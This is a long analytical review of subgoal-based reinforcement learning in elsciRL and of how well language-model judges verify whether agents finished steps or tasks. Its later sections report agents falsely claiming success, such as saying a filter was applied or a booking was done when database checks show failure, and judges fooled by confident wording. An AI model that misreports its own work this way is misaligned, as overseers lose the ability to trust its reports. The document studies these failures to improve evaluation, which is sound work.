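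## What happened when the loop was tested?

Osborne and colleagues tested the loop on four small tasks and compared agents trained with and without the generated subgoals. In 12 comparisons, the subgoals raised the score four times, lowered it three times and left it unchanged five times. All four gains came from one task, and the two largest changes were falls from a near-perfect score to what looks like complete failure.

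### The set-up

The four tasks were Classroom, the frozen lake, and two mazes: a U-shaped one and a larger one called the double-T. Osborne and colleagues took the mazes from *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which had used the ones from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of reinforcement-learning tests for language models.

For each task a person typed one request and the planner wrote two steps, so the whole experiment rests on eight matches.

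Two kinds of agent trained on the results. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each state, so it learns about every state separately. A Deep-Q Network replaces the table with a neural network, so what it learns in one state can carry over to similar ones. Osborne and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the training ten times. They then tested the best of the ten trained agents in ten runs of 1,000 episodes, with no completion bonus.

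In Classroom and on the frozen lake, the agents trained in two versions of the task, one that gave the state as numbers and one that gave it as text from an adapter that doesn't use a language model. The two mazes had one version each. The six versions and two agents give the 12 comparisons.

### The scores

| Task and input | Q-learning, no subgoals | Q-learning, subgoals | Deep-Q, no subgoals | Deep-Q, subgoals |
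|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom, numbers | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.49 | −0.28 |
| Classroom, text | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Frozen lake, numbers | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen lake, text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| U-maze | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Double-T maze | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gains in Classroom range from 0.01 to 0.21. Their practical meaning is hard to judge because Osborne and colleagues call the penalty for failing the task "significant" without giving its size. In the same task, giving the agent text instead of numbers raised the scores by 0.60 for Q-learning and 0.54 for Deep-Q, so the choice of description mattered much more than the subgoals did.

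The maze scores are also on an unexplained scale. In *LMRL Gym*, the agent loses a point for every move that doesn't reach the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. A score of 1.00 is impossible under that rule, so Osborne and colleagues must have used a different one. The most natural reading is that a score near 1 means the agent reached the goal and −0.10 means it never did. Six of the 16 maze scores they report across all conditions are exactly −0.10, as we would expect if that were the lowest possible score.

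If so, the five unchanged scores provide little information. In four cases the agent failed with or without subgoals, and in the fifth it had almost no room to improve.

Scores on the frozen lake are easier to interpret because they are the agent's success rate. The best result without subgoals was 13%, which is very low for such a well-known exercise. The documentation for PyALCS, another learning library, counts an earlier version of the game as solved when an agent averages 0.78 over 100 attempts. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user libertininick reports 0.75 for a Q-learning agent on the slippery four-by-four map, in *Q-Learning Agent playing FrozenLake-v1*. Nobody has verified that figure, but it is in the expected range. The agents in the elsciRL experiment had barely learned the game, so the frozen lake was a poor test of whether subgoals help.

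The Deep-Q agent's scores without subgoals also suggest caution about the whole table. It scored 0.99 in the double-T maze, where the goal is at least 12 moves from the start, but −0.10 in the U-maze, which appears to be much smaller. Osborne and colleagues say the agent did worse than Q-learning because the tasks were so simple, but that doesn't explain why it failed the simpler maze and solved the harder one. Luck in training or an unsuitable setting could easily be responsible, and either could also have affected the scores with subgoals.

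### The same subgoals with different descriptions

The agents also trained on descriptions written by Llama 3.2. These eight comparisons are more favourable to the loop.

| Task | Q-learning, no subgoals | Q-learning, subgoals | Deep-Q, no subgoals | Deep-Q, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Frozen lake | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| U-maze | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
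| Double-T maze | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.99 |

Seven scores rose, three of them by only 0.01, and none fell. The largest change was in the double-T maze, where the Deep-Q agent went from apparent failure to near-perfect. This was the subgoals' best result in the experiment, but it was also a recovery, since the same agent had scored 0.99 in this maze without help before Llama's descriptions replaced the original ones.

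Judging by this table, something besides the subgoals must have contributed to the two large falls, though the published results don't show what it was. Osborne and colleagues explain the falls by saying that instructions can make an agent get stuck at the short-term objective, and they point to the Q-learning results in the mazes. A later section explains how a bonus can do this. But the program stores subgoals as numeric states, so the agents given Llama's descriptions presumably had the same subgoals. With those descriptions, Q-learning in the U-maze scored 0.96 with or without subgoals. If the subgoals alone were enough to make the agent get stuck, it should have got stuck here too.

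Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's descriptions usually hurt the agents. In the double-T maze, they cut the Q-learning score from 0.99 to 0.22. A likely cause is that Llama described different positions in the same words. A Q-learning agent treats two positions with the same description as one state and must make the same move in both. This matters for the matches too, since the search relied on Llama's descriptions.

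### Eight matches

Osborne and colleagues write that they can confirm that the steps are valid and that the matched states "achieve the intended outcomes". Their results table lets readers check this claim step by step. Maze positions list the row first.

| Task | Step, shortened | Matched state | Does the state complete the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Move away from the disruptive student | [1,3] | Plausibly |
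| Classroom | Hand the paper to the teacher | [3,3] | Depends on where the teacher is |
| Frozen lake | Move north until reaching the present | 3 | No, the present is at 15 |
| Frozen lake | Check that the present has been reached by stepping on it | 15 | Yes |
| U-maze | Go to the nearest wall and take a step along it | [2,1] | Too vague to say |
| U-maze | After a dead end, go back and try again | [3,3] | No, this is the goal |
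| Double-T | Choose the correct direction on the outer track | [7,6] | Only long after the choice |
| Double-T | Move to the end of one of the tracks | [7,6] | Apparently one square short |

Only one match is clearly right, and one more is reasonable. In Classroom, the student stands at [4,2], directly between the start at [4,1] and the goal. The user asked the agent to go the long way round, and position [1,3] is well away from the student.

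The second Classroom match is uncertain because the study's text places the teacher at [3,3], while a figure caption places the goal at [4,3]. If the caption is right, the matched state is one square short of the goal, and an agent could earn the bonus without handing over the paper. A strict judge should then reject the match, although the gains in this task suggest that [1,3] and [3,3] were still useful places to send the agent.

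The trouble in the U-maze began with the planner, which wrote general advice on getting out of a maze when the user had asked for two exact positions that the agent should reach. The search then had to find a position for "If the agent reaches a dead end move back", and it returned the goal, although that sentence is a conditional instruction and doesn't describe a state. The other match, [2,1], is the square next to the start, so neither bonus marks progress through the middle of the maze.

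### Testing the defence

Osborne and colleagues defend the frozen-lake match by pointing out that the ice is slippery. The start is in the top row, so the player can't move north but may slide sideways when trying to. The researchers therefore expect the route to run from square 0 to square 3 and then to the present at square 15.

The first half of this is correct. A player who always chooses "up" in the top row stays there, because the ice can only push it left or right. Starting from square 0, such a player reaches square 3 after 18 moves on average and can't fall into a hole on the way. But the step is to continue until reaching the present, which isn't in the top row, so the player will never get to it by going north.

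The second half is worse, because square 3 is a detour whichever way the player goes to the present. On Gymnasium's default four-by-four map, square 3 is a dead end, with a hole below it and only square 2 beside it. From there, the player can go down through square 6, which has a hole on each side, so every possible move there has at least a one-in-three chance of ending in a hole. Or it can go back to the start and down the left side, which it could have done in the first place.

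Osborne and colleagues don't name the map they used, but they say they follow Gymnasium's definition. Their start and goal also fit the default map, so they very probably used that one. The basic error doesn't depend on which map they used, because on every four-by-four map the goal is square 15 and square 3 is a corner.

For the mazes, the defence is that the matched positions lie on the way to the goal, even though the steps don't name positions. This is probably true of [7,6], which is next to the double-T maze's goal at [8,6]. A sample of language-model output in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* also places [7,6] one step from the goal, but this is weaker evidence because the same output puts (6,6) one step from the goal in one sentence and two steps in another.

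However, it is much easier for a square to lie on the way to the goal than to complete a step. Every square on the correct route would meet the easier standard for every step in the plan. The same defence would have applied if the loop had matched "choose the correct direction" to the square next to the start. A validator that used this standard could reject positions in the wrong part of the maze, but it couldn't check whether the search had matched any particular step correctly.

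The frozen-lake match also shows that the human check can miss errors. Osborne and colleagues accepted square 3 as the result of moving "until reaching the present", even though they had built the system, knew the game and had only 16 squares to consider. A reader can find the error by comparing two numbers, but someone who already has an explanation of how the agent might have got there would probably miss it more easily.

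### The best of ten

Testing only the best of ten trained agents can hide how unreliable a method is. Suppose that a single training run has a 20% chance of producing an agent that solves the task. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A method that fails four times out of five would then look almost as good as one that always works. The ten rounds of testing don't solve this, because they all test the same chosen agent. They measure how much its score varies between sets of episodes, but not the variation between training runs, which is usually the larger problem.

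Selecting the best of ten agents makes the two large falls harder to attribute to chance. If the best agent never reached the goal, then presumably none of the ten did, which is unlikely to be bad luck when the same algorithm without subgoals scored 1.00 or 0.99. But this inference depends on how the program chose the best agent. Osborne and colleagues say that they selected it from training, where the agent also earns completion bonuses. If those bonuses counted towards the choice, the program may have chosen an agent that collected more bonuses over one that finished the maze. The falls would then partly reflect the method of selection.

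Osborne and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They say that ten training runs may be too few for definitive results, that in some cases perhaps none of the agents overcame poor exploration, and that it might be worth testing all the trained agents. Their main claim is only that instructions can improve an agent's performance. Four of the 12 comparisons, or 11 of 20 including Llama's descriptions, are consistent with that.

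### What the experiment says about the validator

The experiment compares agents with and without subgoals. The subgoals came from the whole loop, so the scores don't separate the validator's effect from that of the other parts. Measuring its contribution would require running the same planner and search with the validator switched off. That comparison would show no effect if the validator had accepted every first match, because both versions would then produce the same subgoals.

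Osborne and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They publish the user's request, the two steps and the final matches for each task, but not the verdicts, the rejected matches or the number of rounds. The validator may not even have accepted square 3, because the loop may have reached its limit on rounds first.

Eight matches would be too few to establish an error rate in any case. Even if all eight had been right, and each had the same independent chance of being wrong, an error rate as high as 31% would be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

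Another useful comparison would be to give the agent a bonus at random positions. In Classroom, that would show whether the gains came from the content of the steps or whether almost any extra reward away from the student would have helped. Testing subgoals chosen by a person would show how much a correct plan could have added.

These environments are small enough to test the validator directly, without training an agent. On the frozen lake, a person could write a few dozen steps, mark which of the 16 squares complete each one, and ask the validator about every combination of step and square. Thirty steps would give 480 verdicts to compare with the person's markings, enough to estimate separately how often the validator accepts wrong squares and how often it rejects right ones.

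## Can a language model tell whether a single step has been achieved?

The strongest current models can usually tell whether a step has been achieved, but they make too many mistakes to replace a ground-truth checker. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether a robot had completed a subgoal. The best model was right 82.5% of the time, and the other five between 47.5% and 65%. An older test in a text game counted false acceptances and false rejections separately, and its results varied greatly depending on what the judge could read. Some steps are harder to judge because a single state doesn't show whether they have been achieved.

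### State, change and history

"The door is open" describes a state, so a judge can check it by looking at that state alone. "Pick up the key" describes a change, so the judge has to compare the situation before and after a move. Checking "Reach the teacher without touching the student" requires the history of the whole episode.

| Condition | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| State | "The door is open" | sₜ₊₁ |
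| Change | "Pick up the key" | sₜ, aₜ and sₜ₊₁ |
| History | "Reach the teacher without touching the student" | Everything from s₀ to sₜ₊₁ |

Which row a step belongs in can depend on the environment. If the agent starts without a key and can only get one by picking it up, a single state showing that the agent is carrying the key is enough to tell that it has picked it up. If the agent may start with a key, one state isn't enough, because the agent could be carrying a key it never picked up. A designer can also turn a history condition into a state condition by adding a line to the state that records whether the agent has touched the student. Someone then has to write the code that detects the touch, which is most of the work of writing a ground-truth checker.

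The validator in elsciRL judges one matched state, so it suits only the first row. The model in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) uses more evidence, recognising a finished subgoal from the actions and camera frames of the last few steps. That covers most changes, but not a touch that happened before those steps. *RoboJev* (2026) judges whole attempts, but it takes ten evenly spaced frames from its main camera and could miss a brief contact between two of them.

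### A test on 256 moves

In the key-and-door test by Pignatelli and colleagues, each model compared the screens before and after a move. The 256 moves came from an agent that acted at random in MiniHack, a simplified version of the text-based game NetHack, and 171 of them achieved a subgoal.

All the models tested were open, released in 2024 or earlier, and small enough to fit on a single graphics card. The results are therefore dated, but they show how a judge can go wrong. In the table, recall is the share of real achievements that the model accepted, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of the other 85 moves that it accepted.

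| Model | Precision, full screen | Recall | False-acceptance rate | Precision, cropped view | Recall | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77% | 73% | 45% | 78% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91% | 61% | 12% | 79% | 73% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 50% | 4% | 76% | 54% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 49% | 5% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| Command R | 80% | 49% | 25% | 81% | 70% | 33% |
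| Mistral 7B | 96% | 32% | 2% | 96% | 45% | 4% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | accepted nothing | 0% | 0% | 76% | 77% | 49% |

Pignatelli and colleagues rank the models by F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mixtral has the highest F1 score on the full screen, at 0.74. But a judge that accepted every move would score 0.80, higher than any model in the table with either view, because the test contains so many real achievements.

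Llama 3 70B would have been the better validator. It missed half of the achievements but accepted only three wrong moves. If a fifth of the candidates were right, its precision would be about 78%, compared with 29% for Mixtral. Three errors are too few to estimate the false-acceptance rate precisely, though. The rate could be as high as 10%, which would lower precision to about 55%.

Even a low rate of false acceptances can make most acceptances wrong when the model judges every move. If two of 100 moves were real achievements, Llama 3 70B would, at the rates in the table, accept one of them on average and about 3.5 of the other 98, so fewer than a quarter of its acceptances would be correct. The loop in elsciRL avoids this particular problem because the validator judges only a few matches before training.

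### What the judge can read

Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that cropping the screen to the nine-by-nine area around the agent helps, probably because less text then surrounds the important details. F1 rose for five of the seven models, but most of them simply accepted more achievements, whether real or not. Across all seven, the share of real achievements accepted rose from 45% to 63%, while the false-acceptance rate rose from 13% to 30%. Llama 3 70B went from 3 false acceptances to 29, which would make it a much worse validator.

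Telling the judge which action the agent had taken was more useful. On the full screen, false acceptances fell from 78 to 30 across the seven models, while correct acceptances fell only from 535 to 518. The available actions were four directions, "pickup" and "apply", so a judge told that the agent had just walked north could rule out its having picked up a key. The benefit varied by model; Mixtral improved on both counts, but recall for Llama 3 70B fell from 50% to 30%.

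Spacing also affected the results. The main tests put a space between the symbols on the map so that the model would process each square separately. Without the spaces, Llama 3 70B recognised 15 of the 171 achievements on the full screen instead of 85, but it did better on the cropped view. Such large changes suggest that the test measured how well the models could read a map made of typed characters at least as much as whether they understood the subgoals. A judge that reads ordinary sentences, as in elsciRL, could have quite different error rates.

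The wording of the subgoal may also cause errors. The study describes the second subgoal as "unlock the door", but its sample prompt uses "open the door". A door can be unlocked and still shut, so the right verdict may depend on which phrase the prompt contains.

### When the judge picks the subgoals

In a second experiment, the models received no subgoals and had to work out their own before judging the move. The table gives the results on the full screen, except for the smallest Gemma model, which again accepted nothing.

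| Model | Correct acceptances out of 171, subgoals given | Subgoals chosen by the model | False acceptances out of 85, subgoals given | Subgoals chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 165 | 3 | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83 | 153 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 105 | 145 | 10 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 124 | 130 | 38 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 90 | 2 | 53 |
| Command R | 83 | 80 | 21 | 33 |

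One of the two Llama models approved 66 of the 85 moves it should have rejected. Its precision was 71%, barely above the 67% it would have scored by approving every move. These results make it hard to accept Pignatelli and colleagues' claim that both models come close to human performance here.

The sample answers suggest that the models listed subgoals that almost any move achieves. Mixtral listed "Movement" and marked it as achieved because the agent had moved. Llama 3 70B listed "Avoid obstacles" and marked it as achieved because the agent hadn't walked into a wall.

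In a sense these verdicts are correct, and Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to compare them with a human's subgoals. But an agent that earned a bonus for every movement would learn nothing about keys. A validator has the same weakness when the planner's step is vague, because it can give the right verdict on a step that is not worth rewarding.

### Newer models and robot cameras

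Li and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They wrote 240 questions about simulated robot tasks, 80 each on choosing the next action, judging progress and judging completion. Each completion question gave the model a subgoal, an explicit success criterion and two camera views of a single moment. Each progress question gave it views from two moments and asked whether the robot had moved closer to the subgoal.

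| Model | Completion | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 47.5% | 50.0% |

Five of the six models did better on completion, as we would expect if comparing two moments is harder than interpreting one. This is weak evidence because the gaps are only five to ten questions, and Li and colleagues warn that the scores for different skills aren't equivalent measures of difficulty.

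The completion questions resembled a validator's job fairly well in one respect. Some of the wrong cases were near misses, in which the robot had made real progress but hadn't yet met the criterion, and a similarity search would also tend to produce such cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could read the simulator's data, labeled the cases, and a human expert reviewed the labels.

With 80 questions, the true accuracy of GPT-6 Astra could be from about 73% to 89%. Accuracy also combines false acceptances with false rejections, so it can't replace t and f in the formula for precision. A judge that is right 82.5% of the time might be cautious, like Llama 3 70B on the full screen, or much too lenient.

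Errors also add up over a plan. In *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025) propose using vision-language models to score each subgoal of a robot's attempt. They suggest measuring both the judge's accuracy on each subgoal and how often it gets every subgoal in an attempt right. If each verdict has an independent 82.5% chance of being correct, all the verdicts on a five-step plan are correct only 38% of the time. ElMallah and colleagues point out that errors may cluster in practice, because a missed grasp can affect later steps too. Clustering would leave more attempts judged without error.

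GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per question on average, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took 0.28 seconds. The difference hardly matters for a handful of matches before training, but GPT-6 Astra would need about 101 days to judge a million training moves one after another.

Li and colleagues chose the faster Qwen model to control their robot and, with a separate prompt, to check whether each subgoal was complete. Removing that check lowered the success rate on the basic tasks from 66.7% to 60.0%. The basic test seems to have had only 60 attempts, so the difference would be four attempts, but the elsciRL experiment has no such comparison. Even with the check, premature claims of completion remained a major cause of failure.

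### Letting a program decide

If a program can read the environment's state, it can check whether a subgoal has been achieved without a language model. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, each subgoal has a condition in the simulator, such as an object being in the right container. A tracker tests the current subgoal's condition at every step and moves on to the next subgoal once it is true.

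People normally write such conditions. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* uses a language model for most of that work. Before training, the model reads the paper that introduced the survival game Crafter and part of the game's code, then lists the effects each subgoal should have. During play, a rule-based program compares those effects with what has just changed. The full system, SGA-ACR, also uses language models to plan.

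The program reads the text descriptions of two successive observations. Let vₜ(x) be the value of object x at time t, for example the amount of wood the player holds. The change is then

Δₜ = { (x, vₜ(x) − vₜ₋₁(x)) for every x in both observations }
 ∪ { (x, appear) for every x only in the new one }
 ∪ { (x, disappear) for every x only in the old one }

If Δₜ matches the expected effects of a subgoal in the current plan, the program counts that subgoal as achieved. The study gives "Place Table" as an example, but the numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

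| Object | Before | After | Entry in Δₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Table | not listed | listed | appear |
| Health | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the expected effects are that a table appears and the amount of wood falls by 2. Both are in Δₜ, so the agent has placed a table.

Small differences in the rule would change the verdict. The player can see only a nine-by-seven area, so an old table "appears" whenever the player walks towards it. Unless the rule also checks the wood, this would count as placing a table. If the player had exactly two pieces of wood and the description leaves out items that have run out, the entry for wood would be "disappear" instead of −2. A rule that requires −2 would then reject a table the player had placed. "Defeat Zombie" is even harder to judge, because a zombie can disappear from view by dying or by wandering off.

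Such a program could make these errors, but the study does not report any, nor does it give an error rate for the checker. The closest it comes to a test is a comparison after a million moves, in which agents scored 17.6% with the completion bonus and 16.1% without it. That small gap reflects the bonus and the plans as much as the checker.

A language model can also write the check directly as code. In the method of Peng and colleagues, this code calls functions that return what the agent perceives. Either way, the model runs in advance, so the check itself takes almost no compute. A person can also read the check and test it on known cases, which is much harder with a language model's verdict. But a mistake in the code will recur every time the check runs. If the step is to pick up the red key and the code only checks that the agent is carrying some key, the agent will earn the bonus for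 the blue key in every episode.

Checking a step with a program also works only if somebody knows what the step should change. SGA-ACR needs detailed information about the game beforehand, and the study lists this as a notable limitation. Even the frozen lake's full code wouldn't specify what "get past the first hole" should change. A program that compares only two observations can't check "without touching the student" unless it also keeps a record of earlier contact.

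The program must also be able to read the relevant facts. This is easy with Crafter's text descriptions but harder with camera images, and a program that relies on another model to identify the objects will inherit that model's mistakes. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. Measurements showing that the robot has lost its grip on an object can determine the outcome of an attempt without a verdict from the model, so the model has to judge only what the robot can't measure.

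## Can a language model tell whether a whole task has been completed?

The best language-model judges correctly decide whether an agent finished its task about nine times in ten when screenshots show what it did. They do much worse when the agent says it has finished and the evidence is in a database. Unlike the agents in elsciRL, each agent in these studies is itself a language model that operates a phone, a web browser or a company's booking system. The judge reads a record of the attempt afterwards. The judges run on models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

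### Judging phone tasks from screenshots

For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts by four agents at 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and discussed the cases they disagreed on. Before discussion, pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average. About 53% of the attempts succeeded, so a judge that accepted every attempt would be right about that often.

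Six methods combined with five models gave 30 judges. The table shows how often each was right, in percent.

| What the judge works from | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actions and up to 48 screenshots | 86.0 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 85.7 |
| Every screenshot, with the agent's taps marked | 84.7 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
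| Mostly text: the actions and the items on each screen | 79.0 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 84.6 |
| The last screenshot, its items and a summary of the steps | 87.2 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| The last screenshot and its items only | 78.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| A list of required states, checked one by one | 81.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 80.0 |

The method in the top row is the simplest. Wang and colleagues designed it as a baseline and took the other five from existing benchmarks. It came first with three of the models and a close second with the other two. The comparison may have slightly favored their own method, but the method that shows every screenshot did nearly as well with GPT-5-mini and Gemini.

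Image quality mattered more than the number of images. For about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% of the time with 192 blurry ones. With three full-resolution screenshots, it was right 87.1% of the time.

### Checking a list of required states

The method in the bottom row resembles the loop in elsciRL. A language model splits the task into states that the agent must reach, then judges each one against short runs of screenshots. This method scored between 78% and 84%, below the simple method with every model, mainly because it rejected successful attempts far more often.

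| Model | Recall, simple method | Recall, required states | Precision, simple method | Precision, required states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 92.5% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 63.8% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 79.5% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 93.3% | 79.7% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 83.0% |

If a task passes only when every state on the list passes, errors add up as they do over a plan. With five required states, a judge that recognised each one 91.4% of the time would recognise all five only 64% of the time (0.914⁵ ≈ 0.64), about the rate GPT-5-mini achieved. The list may also be wrong. Hounwanou and colleagues audited plans in which most of the steps matched no true subgoal, and a judge that requires an unnecessary state will fail an agent that sensibly skipped it.

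Splitting the task may not be the cause, however, because the required-states method also looked at short runs of screenshots instead of the whole attempt and used a more random setting for the model's output. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It tests two judges that both received the last screenshot and the full list of actions, only one of which split the task into subgoals. Splitting made very little difference. Across two agents and two benchmarks, the judge that split the task did between 0.2 percentage points worse and 1.7 points better than the other.

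The required-states judge with GPT-5-mini had the highest precision of all 30 judges, which matters to anyone who relies on a judge's acceptances. Its figures imply that it accepted about 6% of failed attempts, compared with 14% for the simple method with the same model. If only a fifth of attempts were successful, its precision would be about 73%, compared with 63% for the simple method. But it would be a poor way to measure how good an agent is, because its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for the simple method.

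### Too strict or too lenient

To find out why judges fail, Wang and colleagues picked out the attempts that at least four of the five borrowed methods got wrong. There were 48 such attempts with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them false rejections, and 78 with Qwen, 71 of them false acceptances. Only 22 attempts were on both lists.

| Cause | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| **False rejections** | | |
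| The judge relied on the last screenshot | 12 | 1 |
| The judge expected more than the task required | 9 | 4 |
| The change didn't show on any screen | 7 | 1 |
| No screen confirmed an action such as a deletion | 2 | 1 |
| **False acceptances** | | |
| The judge overlooked a condition | 5 | 27 |
| The agent had done only part of the task | 5 | 27 |
| The screen merely looked right | 8 | 17 |

In one false rejection, the agent created a folder and then opened a different one, so the last screenshot didn't show the new folder. In one false acceptance, the agent was supposed to find the nearest car park. It opened one of the search results, and the judges accepted this without checking that the result was the nearest. In another, the agent typed a note with the right title and text but never saved it.

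Two people independently sorted a sample of 30 cases and agreed on 29, so the categories are fairly clear. The counts also depend on the methods, because two of the five give the judge only the last screenshot, which makes it easy to miss earlier events. Those two methods alone can't account for these cases, though, since at least two of the other three must also have failed.

GPT-5-mini wasn't strict with every method either. Given every screenshot, it recognised 95.5% of the successes but accepted about 15% of the failures. Qwen accepted about 40% of the failures when given the same screenshots. Someone choosing a validator would therefore need to test the model and the method together, since a model that is strict with one prompt may be less strict with another.

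### Web tasks, and checkers that reject correct answers

Results from an earlier test with web browsers look much worse. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts to label 1,302 attempts at tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules. None of 12 language-model judges reached a precision of 70%. The closest, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

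Much of the gap probably arises because a smaller share of the web attempts succeeded. Lù and colleagues give success rates by agent for three of their five benchmarks, and the rates based on expert judgments average about 27%, roughly half the share in the phone test. If that average held for all the attempts, the GPT-4o judge would have accepted about 13% of the failures, slightly fewer than the 15% accepted by the most accurate phone judge. With the phone test's share of successes, the GPT-4o judge's precision would be about 87%. It may therefore not have been much more lenient than the phone judge, though it did miss more of the real successes.

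The study also compared the benchmarks' own ground-truth checkers with the experts' judgments. These programs had a precision of 83.8%, better than any of the language models, but a recall of only 55.9%. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. In any study that treats a program's verdict as the truth, some of the judge's apparent false acceptances may therefore be the program's mistakes.

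The language models made other kinds of mistakes. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the basket, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the attempt.

### When the agent says it has finished

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task but the environment's state shows that it hasn't. The workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how common false successes are and whether judges notice them.

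Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After each conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed this check. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. For example, "successfully" or "you're all set" indicated a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human indicated an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 messages that matched both lists or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

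The share of failures that a model claimed were successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. According to Advani, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion without checking it.

Five models then judged a sample of about 300 conversations. Each gave a verdict and a confidence c between 0 and 1, which Advani turned into a suspicion score s, equal to c for "not completed" and 1 − c for "completed". The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning for a randomly chosen false success F and a randomly chosen real success T:

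AUROC = P( s(F) > s(T) ) + ½ P( s(F) = s(T) )

A judge that always found the false success more suspicious would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt, and the best score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's last message. Giving the judges the official task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the best score.

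Confident wording explains some of this. In a small experiment, Advani had honest admissions of failure rewritten as confident claims and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But removing the last message raised Claude's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges must also have had trouble with the remaining evidence.

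### The classifiers that beat the judges

Advani trained simple text classifiers that did better. They count words and pairs of words, much like the bag of words, and learn which ones are associated with false successes. On tasks that were not in their training data, they scored between 0.83 and 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.83.

The comparison favours the classifiers in two ways. They were trained on thousands of labelled conversations from the same benchmark, while the judges saw no examples. They can also gain something just by recognising certain confident phrases, because a conversation counts as a false success only if its last message contains one, and no such rule applies to the real successes. Advani found that hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed the score, and that a classifier could do nearly as well without the last message.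 Both checks are useful, but they used a random split in which the same tasks could appear in training and testing. When a classifier was trained on airline conversations and tested on the shop's, or the reverse, the average score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much above the best judge.

Advani also reports that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each may flag the same share of conversations. The published figures don't support this. When each flags 10%, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, and the judge finds 13% with a precision of 58%. On a single set of conversations, the one that finds more must also have the higher precision. The share of false successes in each set follows from

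share = precision × share flagged / recall

By this calculation, false successes make up 7% of the classifier's set and 45% of the judge's. If a judge flags a tenth of that second set, it can find at most 22% of the false successes in it.

Results from a second benchmark, AppWorld, provide even less evidence about judges. Its agents write programs that use simulated email, shopping and payment services, and some agents record "success" or "fail" when they stop. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts with such a record, the agent recorded "success". Using these records is a better way to label false successes because it doesn't depend on phrasing, but it excludes attempts that ended without a report and two agent designs that never report failure.

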